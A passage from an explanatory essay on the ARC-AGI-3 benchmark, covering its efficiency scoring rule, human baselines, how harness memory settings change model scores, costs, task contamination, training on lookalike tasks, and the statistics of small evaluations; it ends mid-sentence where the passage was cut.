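About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. Games that failed went back to their designers, who could watch recordings to see where people had got stuck. Harth skipped this trial stage. Because the foundation threw out or revised whatever people could not do, the games are a selected sample, and the benchmark cannot reveal tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people.

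ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each public game. All ten people who tried r11l completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. Across the 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) ended in a complete solution. OpenAI used the same kind of records to estimate that human testers would average 48% under the scoring rule for models.

At launch, however, the foundation announced that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. The first figure means that at least two people completed each game. The second is an average over games, with deductions for wasted moves. momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, called the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning the foundation had chosen its measures to get a striking result. The complaint about the 100% is fair, but the models also scored far below OpenAI's 48%, so the launch did reveal a real weakness in them,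 at least as the foundation ran them.

### From moves to a percentage

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs as well as how many levels the player completes. The foundation calls the measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each completed level, it divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took, and squares the result:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

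Here $h_l$ is the human baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ is the model's action count. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not add to the count. An uncompleted level scores zero.

In an example from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the baseline for a level is 10 actions. A model that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

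The cap limits the reward for beating the baseline. At launch it was 100%, so a faster solution earned nothing extra. It is now 115%, and a model can use the surplus from one level to make up for a weaker performance on another. (The technical report prints the 1.15 inside the square, which would allow 132%, but its text and the documentation both give 115%.)

The foundation then averages the levels, giving level 1 a weight of one, level 2 a weight of two, and so on. For a game with $n$ levels of which the model completed the first $k$, the score is

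$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first fraction prevents a model from getting full marks by playing only some of the levels very well. A model that completes four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the unweighted average over all games.

These rules can give partial progress a score close to zero. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. If a model completes only the first three levels and takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 21, or about 7%. If it did this in one game out of ten and completed nothing in the others, its benchmark score would be 0.7%, compared with 5% if only completed levels counted. Even a model that completed every level of every game would score only 11% if it always took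 three times as many actions as the baseline.

The foundation is strict because it wants to measure how fast a player learns, and a program that tries everything until something works has learned very little. The two best entries in the 2025 preview competition both relied on searching through as many actions as possible, and the winner scored 12.58% this way. Without the square in the scoring rule, a model that took twice as many actions as people would still get half marks, which the foundation considered too generous.

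momom2 objected that the result is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a model matches the best human. That overstates it, since a model 25% slower than the baseline still gets 64% for a level. But the rule is a poor instrument for watching early progress, because it squeezes very different performances into the bottom few percent. Publishing the share of levels completed next to the efficiency score would have shown much more about the models that scored below 1%.

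In official runs, the foundation saves money by stopping a model once it has taken five times the human number of actions on a level. The model in the 100-action example would have been stopped at 50 actions and scored zero. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes the effect on scores as negligible because a level completed that slowly is worth less than 4% anyway. This is true of the level itself, but a model has to complete each level to reach the next. A model that is slow to understand level 2 therefore also loses the chance to do well on levels 3 to 6, which carry most of the weight.

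#### Which humans set the baseline?

Published accounts disagree about the baseline because the foundation changed it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that at launch on 25 March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of about ten first-time players and the cap was 100%. By the 20 April version of the technical report, the foundation had switched to the median player on each level and raised the cap to 115%.

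ARC Prize gives two reasons. First, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, and the second-best player was often someone who had been lucky. Second, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100%.

Suppose five people complete a level, in 8, 10, 12, 15 and 30 actions. The old baseline is 10 and the new one is 12, so a model that takes 12 actions would have scored 69% under the old rule and gets 100% under the new one. With an even number of finishers, the foundation takes the slower of the middle two. The old and new baselines are therefore identical where only two or three people completed a level. The overall effect on scores was small, about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

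The median excludes anyone who failed to complete the level. The "median tested human" that the foundation compares models with is therefore the median *successful* human, who is better than the median participant on any level that many people failed.

### What a harness does

Like the harness James wrote, the official harness turns each screen into text for the model and carries out the action in the model's reply. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Agent*, the reply can be ordinary text that names an action or a structured message that gives the action and, for a click, its coordinates.

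The harness also controls the model's memory. Nothing carries over from one request to the next unless it is sent again, so in a game of several hundred moves, someone has to decide which earlier screens, notes and reasoning to include in each new request.

The foundation deliberately kept its harness minimal. In the original prompt, it told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn, but did not mention ARC-AGI. The foundation later reworded the prompt to invite the model to leave itself notes, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. So even the common set-up has not been the same for every model.

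OpenAI investigated the harness after GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

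A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, that limit allows a history of only about 40 screens. The last levels of some games take people around 50 moves, so a model could lose access to the start of a level before finishing it.

OpenAI ran Sol again with two standard settings of its own service. One kept the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games roughly tripled, from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The official score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so comparing it with the 38.3%, as news reports often do, overstates the improvement as fivefold. For the same reason, the 38.3% does not show that Sol was better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on the semi-private games in the official set-up.

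In September the foundation ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the semi-private games. It calls the minimal one the Standard harness. The other, the Provider Adapter harness, uses the memory features that a model's developer provides, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published the score and cost at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers:

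| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

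Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be chance, but the gap between the harnesses is far too large to be chance. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one.

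In the Standard column, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, which supports OpenAI's explanation. A plausible reason is that a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. With low effort, some of that thinking becomes private and is lost. The foundation did not test this, and one run at each setting is too few to settle it.

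Newer models show the same gap. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% in the Provider Adapter harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. The choice of harness can also change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Standard ranking with 81.2%, but ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that gives one score per model without naming the harness, lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The same column lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, its score in the Standard harness. Readers who compare scores in that column will credit the models with some improvement that came from the software around them.

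### Which set-up is fair?

The foundation argues that the test should measure a model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of whoever built its harness. It compares a model taking the official test to a person who walks into the testing centre unprepared, and thinks a future AGI should also manage without help designed for the task. A shared, minimal interface also allows direct comparison between companies.

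The *ARC-AGI-3* report concludes that specially engineered harnesses do well on games their builders have seen but don't carry over to unfamiliar ones. Its main evidence comes from researchers the foundation hired to build harnesses by hand for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. The foundation then tested those harnesses on the full public set. One from Duke University let the model write code to search the record of its own moves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with this harness on a variant of the game tr87, compared with 0% without it. On bp35, the model scored 0% both with and without the harness.

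The example does not fully support that conclusion. According to the report, tr87 was not among the three games the researchers were working on, so the harness seems to have carried over to at least one other game. And bp35 is one of the hardest public games for people, with two complete solutions in 14 attempts, compared with six in 12 for tr87. The 0% may therefore reflect the difficulty of bp35 as much as its unfamiliarity. The two results do show that a harness can take the same model from total failure to near-perfect play, and that its effect on one game does not reliably predict its effect on another.

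OpenAI replies that no harness is neutral. It trains its models to think privately, keep those thoughts and summarise them when the conversation gets long, and its products work the same way. A harness that discards the thoughts tests the model under conditions its users rarely meet. The common set-up may also have treated companies unequally. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether the foundation had used an older type of connection that lacked features already available for Claude.

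Chollet responded with a rule that excludes any harness that was made to solve the benchmark or has knowledge of the benchmark's format built in. The rule allows general-purpose settings if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He accepted that companies would then use different settings, provided that the settings and costs are clearly reported.

This rule allows retained reasoning and compaction but would not allow the harness that James adjusted over four months to suit one dungeon. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. That is a reason not to use it to rank companies, but it is not a sign of cheating, since rivals can use their own memory features, as Google's result shows.

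The rule will be hard to apply in borderline cases. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company developed a general feature with ARC-AGI-3 in mind. The foundation also expects good ideas to move from harnesses into models, so a feature that counts as outside help now may later be part of the model. It gives the example of written-out reasoning, which began as a way for outside researchers to prompt GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

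The Provider Adapter score is the better evidence of what LLMs can do. The people in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, so it makes little sense to compare them with a model whose earlier reasoning has been erased. The Standard score more narrowly measures how well a model copes when it must write down everything it will need. Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that a model can do this well.

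The foundation also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own programs. Human participants had no such help, not even a scratch pad, so the foundation treats the PRO-LONG results as the performance of the model and its tools together. These results are evidence about what an LLM can achieve with other software, which eggsyntax had already distinguished from what an LLM can do alone.

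The foundation now publishes and labels results from both harnesses, but comparisons over time still need care. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

### What a run costs

Games are expensive to run because each move requires another request, and each request contains a large part of the history. GPT-5.5 cost about $10,000 to test and scored 0.43%. The foundation's policy limits each run to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs in the table exceeded that. Together they come to about $359,000 at list prices.

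These prices are part of the reason the foundation reports single runs instead of averages and stops models that use too many actions. Most independent researchers also can't afford to run the test. A hobbyist can rerun ten logic puzzles on every new model for a few dollars, but repeating the Astra tests even once would cost more than many research grants.

The cost per run can fall when a model improves. In both harnesses, Astra's cheapest run used maximum reasoning effort, presumably because better reasoning let it finish games in fewer moves. Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper than Standard runs at every setting. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that companies charge for) and took less than a third of the time.

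Human players cost much less than Astra. The foundation paid participants at least $115 per session plus $5 for each game they completed. ARC Prize calculates a cost of $12.78 per attempt before bonuses, based on nine games a session. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, or 27 times as much. But the human figure includes failed attempts. If 42% of attempts succeed, as on the public games, a completed game costs about $35 including the bonus, and Astra costs about ten times as much.

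On the older grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 had already reached about the human average for less than human testers were paid. It scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, while the testers had received $5 per task plus an attendance fee of $115 to $150, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

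## How secret tasks lose their value

Keeping tasks secret stops developers from training a model on those exact tasks, but they can still train it on thousands of similar ones, or release whichever version happens to score best.

### Published tasks

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The most direct cause is publishing the tasks, because developers collect training text from the web.

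Scale AI at first withheld the puzzles and solutions in EnigmaEval, its benchmark of more than a thousand puzzles from puzzle competitions, partly because the puzzles' authors did not want them widely distributed. Scale Labs released the complete dataset in July 2026. However, the puzzles originally came from online archives, so some models may have trained on them even while the benchmark was officially private. Keeping tasks secret prevents this only if they have not already been published.

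A lower score on private tasks than on public ones is a common sign of contamination. Poetiq, a startup that builds software around other companies' models, noticed that many models did much worse on ARC's semi-private tasks than on its public ones, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Contamination is a likely explanation, but the semi-private tasks may also have been harder. Poetiq expected a smaller drop on ARC-AGI-2, where it considered the two sets better matched.

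Once a benchmark's tasks are public, hiding its name does little to stop models from recognising them. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes testing models on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games without showing them the benchmark's name or the games' identifiers. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games did, so they could still have recognised a game from its appearance or from how it responded to moves.

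### Tasks on a company's servers

Testing a commercial model usually requires sending the tasks to the company that runs it. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that this creates some risk of the semi-private tasks leaking. The ARC Prize Foundation cannot easily check whether companies keep their promise not to store the tasks.

In June 2026, Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it store their prompts and the model's replies for 30 days. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation refused to run its private tasks on those terms, but offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. A company can store prompts without training on them, but outsiders cannot see what happens to them.

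A stored game reveals more than a stored grid puzzle, because the record of a successful game contains every screen and the winning moves, while the request for a grid puzzle contains the question but not the official answer.

Harth's ten problems were exposed in the same way, because Harth tested o1 through an ordinary subscription. The practical risk was small, since the problems came without solutions and were mixed in with an enormous number of other conversations. To remove the risk entirely, testers would have to run the model on a computer they control, and companies rarely let outsiders do this with their best models.

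### Checking for memorised answers

A tester who suspects that a model has memorised an answer can change the problem slightly. In the letter puzzle, the correct answer for L S L G N is N G S. If the tester replaces the row with P D P K W, a model that applies the rule will answer W K D, while one that has only memorised the original answer will fail.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, into templates and varied the names and numbers. The models they tested, all now long out of date, were small open models from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Most scored lower on the variants than on the originals, which suggested that familiarity had inflated the original scores. Adding an irrelevant remark to a problem lowered scores much more, but this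 showed that the models were easily distracted, not that they had memorised answers.

A test that uses an invented language is further from anything a model could have read. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to models in plain English, without sample sentences. They chose rules that made correct output look very unlike ordinary text. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and a Qwen model with and without written-out thinking.

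One prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English, called them the building blocks of a new language, and asked for a story in that language. Another listed the same pairs but asked for a story in ordinary English. The rare pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical new-language story and 0.2% in its typical English story. So the model was following the instruction, not just repeating letters it had recently seen. Llama's results for the two prompts were too similar to tell apart reliably.

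Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. This is good evidence that the models did not remember the answers, although GPT-4o's training data is not public. But the prompts stated the unfamiliar rules, so the models only had to apply them. In an ARC task, the harder part is discovering the rule.

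Altering a problem also doesn't show whether a model has practised that type of puzzle, only whether it has memorised the answer. A model that has practised on thousands of reverse-and-delete puzzles will solve P D P K W just as easily as L S L G N.

### Training on lookalikes

Lookalike training means training a model on new tasks that resemble a benchmark's, without access to the test tasks. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a developer can have a model write new tasks in the benchmark's format, have a model solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this process can produce millions of tasks. Grid puzzles suit this method well because a computer can check an answer instantly.

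*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives a small example. Its training tasks came from RE-ARC, a collection of 400 programs that each generate new grids for one of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks. The researchers took 80 input-output pairs from each program and grouped them into 8,000 tasks, each with three pairs as examples and one as the test. They set aside 6,360 of these tasks to collect worked solutions for training.

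Training on lookalike tasks is legitimate. The public training tasks are meant to be trained on, and the team that won the foundation's 2025 competition relied heavily on artificially generated tasks. Its small model still scored only 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so lookalikes do not automatically make a benchmark easy.

Companies seldom disclose whether they train their leading models this way. The foundation found a clue while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's prompt presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's written reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches ARC's colour code. Even a model that knew ARC's ten colours but matched them to the digits at random would get both right only once in 90 tries on average.

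The model had almost certainly learned the code from material about ARC. But that material could have been public software or online discussion, so the clue does not show that Google generated lookalike tasks, let alone saw the private ones. The foundation says it cannot tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it raised the score.

*ARC Prize 2025* calls the underlying problem "knowledge overfitting". In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, so a private test set reveals the problem. A reasoning model can also solve tasks that differ somewhat from its training examples. If a developer trains the model on enough varied puzzles of one type, almost every private task of that type will be close to one the model has practised. The model then does well on the private set, but might do badly on an equally difficult task of a type it had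 not been trained on.

The foundation overstates the difference when it says human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way, since people also reason better about familiar subjects. But a person doesn't need to see thousands of grid puzzles to solve a new one.

A tester can make lookalike tasks less useful by hiding the type of task as well as the tasks themselves. ARC-AGI-3 does this by keeping many mechanics out of its public games. Epoch AI generated positions for its *Chess Puzzles* that appear nowhere else, but any developer can still train a model on chess. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) has almost the same design but hides even more than ARC-AGI-3 does. It uses a variant of a well-known game that Epoch AI will not name, and Epoch AI also withholds the prompt, sample positions and models' transcripts.

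Comparing scores on the two sets could help reveal preparation for chess puzzles. But a model might also do better at chess because people have written so much about it. Companies whose models take the mystery test still receive the positions, so this defence also depends partly on trust.

### Choosing models by their scores

A benchmark can influence a model even if neither its tasks nor similar ones enter the training data. Developers produce many versions of a model, and a company that tests each one on a benchmark and releases the one with the highest score has selected partly for luck.

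Suppose five versions of a model each have an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The best of the five will score about 56 on average, but the same version would average 50 on fresh tasks. If the versions differ in ability, picking the top scorer also favours skill at this kind of puzzle over skills the benchmark does not test.

Secrecy helps if the company gets only one official score, after it has chosen which version of its model to release. But the company can still make that choice using public tasks or its own imitations of the secret ones, which will favour much the same versions as the secret tasks would.

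Companies have a reason to optimise for ARC-AGI scores, since four leading developers reported them when they released models in 2025. The Decoder argued that once a benchmark has prestige and prize money attached, companies will optimise until they reach the target score. This is plausible, but direct evidence is hard to find because companies rarely publish results for the versions they discard.

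### The dispute over Claude Opus 5

On 24 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a new high score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% less than two months earlier. ARC Prize credited the improvement to stronger logical reasoning. It saw Opus 5 translate a game into algebraic notation and write equations for reflections, which it had not seen any earlier model do.

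Guanghan Ning, a researcher at Fleet AI, had a separate private set of puzzle games called Witness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about level with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern fitted training on genre-specific data, but said Witness could not show what data Anthropic had used. Anthropic had not explained the improvement.

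Greg Kamradt, the ARC Prize Foundation's president, replied that the results did not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. He said the first game might not test novelty, because its mechanics were familiar. The second might be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. He also noted that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, and that judging the breadth of the improvement would require detailed results from additional unfamiliar games.

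Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though they were much smaller than its gains on ARC-AGI-3. Ning compared this with coding benchmarks, where models first mastered simple, heavily targeted tests such as HumanEval, then regularly updated competitions, and eventually became useful coding agents. Training aimed at ARC-AGI-3 might similarly lead to general skill as researchers added more varied tasks.

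Kamradt was right about the two individual games. Witness takes its name and style from a 2016 video game whose basic rules players have documented online, so a model could recognise some of those rules without any training on ARC lookalikes. The difference in overall improvement is better evidence for Ning's reading, but it could also come from how the two benchmarks present their games.

In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much presentation matters on 17 private games. The results, published in September, used almost the same scoring rule as ARC-AGI-3 but counted only the first five levels of each game. These scores come from a separate round of tests and should not be compared with July's 43.4.

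Their usual harness gives the model a text description of the board and a memory for its hypotheses. In a second set-up, they replaced the description with the raw 64-by-64 grid, the size ARC-AGI-3 uses. In a third, they also removed the memory and other aids, which made the harness similar to ARC's.

| Test and set-up | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, official set-up | 30.2 | 1.5 | 28.7 |
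| Witness, usual harness | 30.6 | 22.8 | 7.8 |
| Witness, raw grid | 30.3 | 11.0 | 19.3 |
| Witness, minimal harness | 11.3 | 3.3 | 8.0 |

Switching to the raw grid halved Opus 4.8's score and hardly affected Opus 5's. So one of Opus 5's main gains was the ability to read a screen from thousands of separate cells. Either practice on ARC lookalikes or a general improvement in handling grids would produce this ability. In both cases, it would raise the ARC-AGI-3 score without making the model better at working out rules.

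The minimal harness gives the closest comparison with ARC-AGI-3. With that harness, Opus 5 scored about three and a half times as high as Opus 4.8 on the Witness puzzles, compared with 20 times as high on ARC-AGI-3. This supports Ning's later view that the gain was real but larger on the famous benchmark. It doesn't show why the gain was larger, because the games also differ. Every Witness puzzle involves drawing a path across a board, while ARC-AGI-3 covers many kinds of game.

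### When practice counts as general skill

One could object that training on lookalike tasks is simply learning. We don't doubt that a student knows algebra because she practiced on a thousand problems. If a model can solve any new grid puzzle, it may seem unfair to discount that ability because it came from practice.

A student who does well on an algebra exam after practicing for it has learned algebra, and the exam measures that fairly. But the same marks don't show that the student can quickly master any unfamiliar subject, which is the kind of inference people want to draw from ARC-AGI. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, success on tasks that practice already covers counts for little. Someone who defines generality as breadth of performance can ignore how the model acquired the skill, but still has to show that it extends beyond grid puzzles.

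Skill gained by practising on tasks that resemble the secret ones counts as general to the extent that it helps with tasks unlike those practised. General skill should also make new kinds of task quicker to learn. A model that needs another million examples for every new type of puzzle is learning separate skills, however many types it can solve.

To test whether training on lookalikes teaches a model anything beyond that type of puzzle, a tester can train only one of two identical copies on them, then give both copies tasks progressively further from the training. For the letter puzzle, the tester could start with new rows of letters under the same rule, then change the rule, and finally set a task with no letters, such as working out how an unfamiliar machine responds to its controls. If the trained copy's advantage disappears when the rule changes, it has learned only that type of puzzle.

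Ning and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on Qwen3.8-27B, a much weaker model than Opus 5. They trained it on 22 games with hidden rules and tested it on their 17 private games, whose rules had not appeared in the training. To avoid rewarding luck, they used eight separate games to choose which stage of the training to test. The model's score rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67.

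After training on puzzle games, the model's average score also rose by 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 2.1 to 6.2) on four outside benchmarks, which involve deciphering invented codes, discovering physical laws, and choosing experiments to test a hypothesis. The clearest gains were in deciphering codes and choosing informative experiments. Such training can therefore teach something that carries over to other tasks. But the gains were modest, the model still failed most of the private levels, and the same training did not help a smaller Qwen model.

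Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment on Opus 5, because they would need a copy without whatever special practice it received. The nearest substitute is to compare successive models' gains on a famous benchmark with their gains on less familiar private ones. OpenAI's models show a pattern similar to Anthropic's. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 score in the Standard harness rose about eightfold, while the Witness score on the first five levels of each game rose only from 23.0 to 27.6. However, testing only the early levels would miss most of Astra's improvement. Across all 20 levels of each game, the Witness score more than tripled, from 3.4 to 11.3.

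In a further test on eight public Witness games, the leading models Opus 5 and Astra scored 59.9 and 63.7 without help. When Ning and colleagues wrote out each game's rules in the prompt, the scores rose to 97.8 and 98.6, while general advice of the same length added only about four or five points. Most of the points the models lost without help therefore came from failing to discover the rules efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 is also meant to test rule discovery, but a high score there does not guarantee that a model will discover rules equally well in an unfamiliar kind of game.

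## What a handful of problems can show statistically

A model's score on ten problems can mislead even if the tester kept them secret and nobody trained the model on similar ones, because a different ten might have suited the model better or worse. Statistics can show how large this effect is, why a score may stay flat while a model steadily improves, and how far a flat or rising score should shift someone's belief that LLMs can reach AGI.

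### The margin of error on ten problems

The best score on Harth's private set stayed at one out of ten for about a year. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of questions the tester could have asked. The tester wants to know the model's true success rate, which is the share of questions in that population it would solve.

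A score of one out of ten is compatible with a wide range of true rates. If the true rate were just under 45%, the model would solve one problem or none about 2.5% of the time. If it were about 0.3%, the model would solve at least one about 2.5% of the time. Rates outside these limits would make the result even less likely, so the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The same calculation for other scores gives:

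| Problems solved out of ten | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 5 | 19% to 81% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

A true success rate of 30% is consistent with solving either one or three problems out of ten. Even a score of ten out of ten would be consistent with a model that fails almost a third of such problems.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, consider the exact method too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval, which comes to about 2% to 40% for one out of ten and 11% to 60% for three. Their main target is the usual textbook formula for the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true rate:

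$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ problems is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and testers usually go about two standard errors either side of the score to get a 95% interval. For one out of ten, this gives −9% to 29%, although no model can have a negative success rate. For zero out of ten, it gives 0% to 0%, as if the tester had proved that the model could never solve such a problem. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, these intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

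The formula works reasonably well for 120 tasks, the size of ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set. At a score of 50%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 41% to 59%.

Running the same problems again averages out the luck in the model's answers, but not the luck in which problems the tester chose, which can only be reduced by adding more problems. Miller works through a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly across questions, from 0% to 100%. Asking every question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, so the standard error stays at least about 58% of its original size.

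### Comparing two models on the same problems

Comparing two models is fairer when both attempt the same problems, because neither can get an easier set. Only the problems that one model solves and the other fails help to separate them. After the year in which the score stayed at one out of ten, o3-mini-high solved three of Harth's problems. Assuming these included the one already solved, it gained two and lost none.

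If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of both changes being gains would be ½ × ½, or one in four. With five changes, the chance of all being gains would fall to about 3%.

The probability that the models were equally good differs from the one in four because it also depends on what was plausible beforehand. Newer models are usually better, but someone who already expected an improvement learned little from the two extra problems.

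A tester can work out in advance how large an improvement a test is likely to detect. For a test with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, Miller's formula is approximately

$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference the test will reliably detect, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the two models varies from question to question. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's score on a question varies by chance between attempts, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of attempts per question. With Miller's illustrative values (1/9 for $\omega^2$ and 1/6 for each $\sigma^2$) and one attempt per question, the smallest difference a 120-task test would reliably detect is about 17 points. For a ten-task test, it is about 59 points, or six problems. The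 formula is rough for such a small set, but a ten-problem test can clearly miss a very large improvement. Detecting a three-point difference would take nearly 1,000 questions even if neither model's scores varied by chance between attempts.

### Why related problems count for fewer

These calculations assume that each problem provides separate evidence. Ten letter puzzles that all involve reversing a row and deleting repeats don't, because a model will probably solve most of them or fail most of them, depending on whether it can do those two steps.

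Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, $r$. It is 0 if success on one problem tells the tester nothing extra about success on another, and 1 if a model always solves either all of them or none. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the variance of an average over one group of equally correlated results. From this it follows that $n$ problems are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

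independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten problems are worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7. At a score of 50%, this nearly doubles the standard error, from 16 points to 30. Writing more puzzles of the same kind barely helps. A hundred would be worth 3.3, and no number can be worth more than 1/0.3, which is also about 3.3.

The right value of $r$ depends on what the tester wants to conclude. Ten letter puzzles may give nearly independent evidence about letter puzzles, but they are all one kind of task, so ten problems of ten unrelated kinds would be much better evidence about reasoning in general than a hundred letter puzzles. The tester can't estimate $r$ from a set with only one kind of problem, so the 0.3 here is just an example.

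In larger benchmarks, researchers can measure the overlap. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has thousands of questions generated from a set of rules, about 45 per rule. Questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, so the whole benchmark was statistically equivalent to only about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widened the margin of error from ±1.2 points to ±7.5, and three leading models that had scored within a point of one another could no longer be ranked.

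*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar problem in MMLU-Pro, an exam with about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. It compared neighboring models in the top ten. Four of the nine gaps were too small for the exam to measure reliably, and the number rose to six after adjusting for related questions within a subject. To separate the fourth and fifth models, a tester would need 13,621 questions instead of 432.

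### How steady improvement can look like stagnation and then a leap

A large jump in a score can be far too big for luck to explain and still misrepresent how fast the model improved. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, shows why. In a common version, the chance that a model solves a problem is

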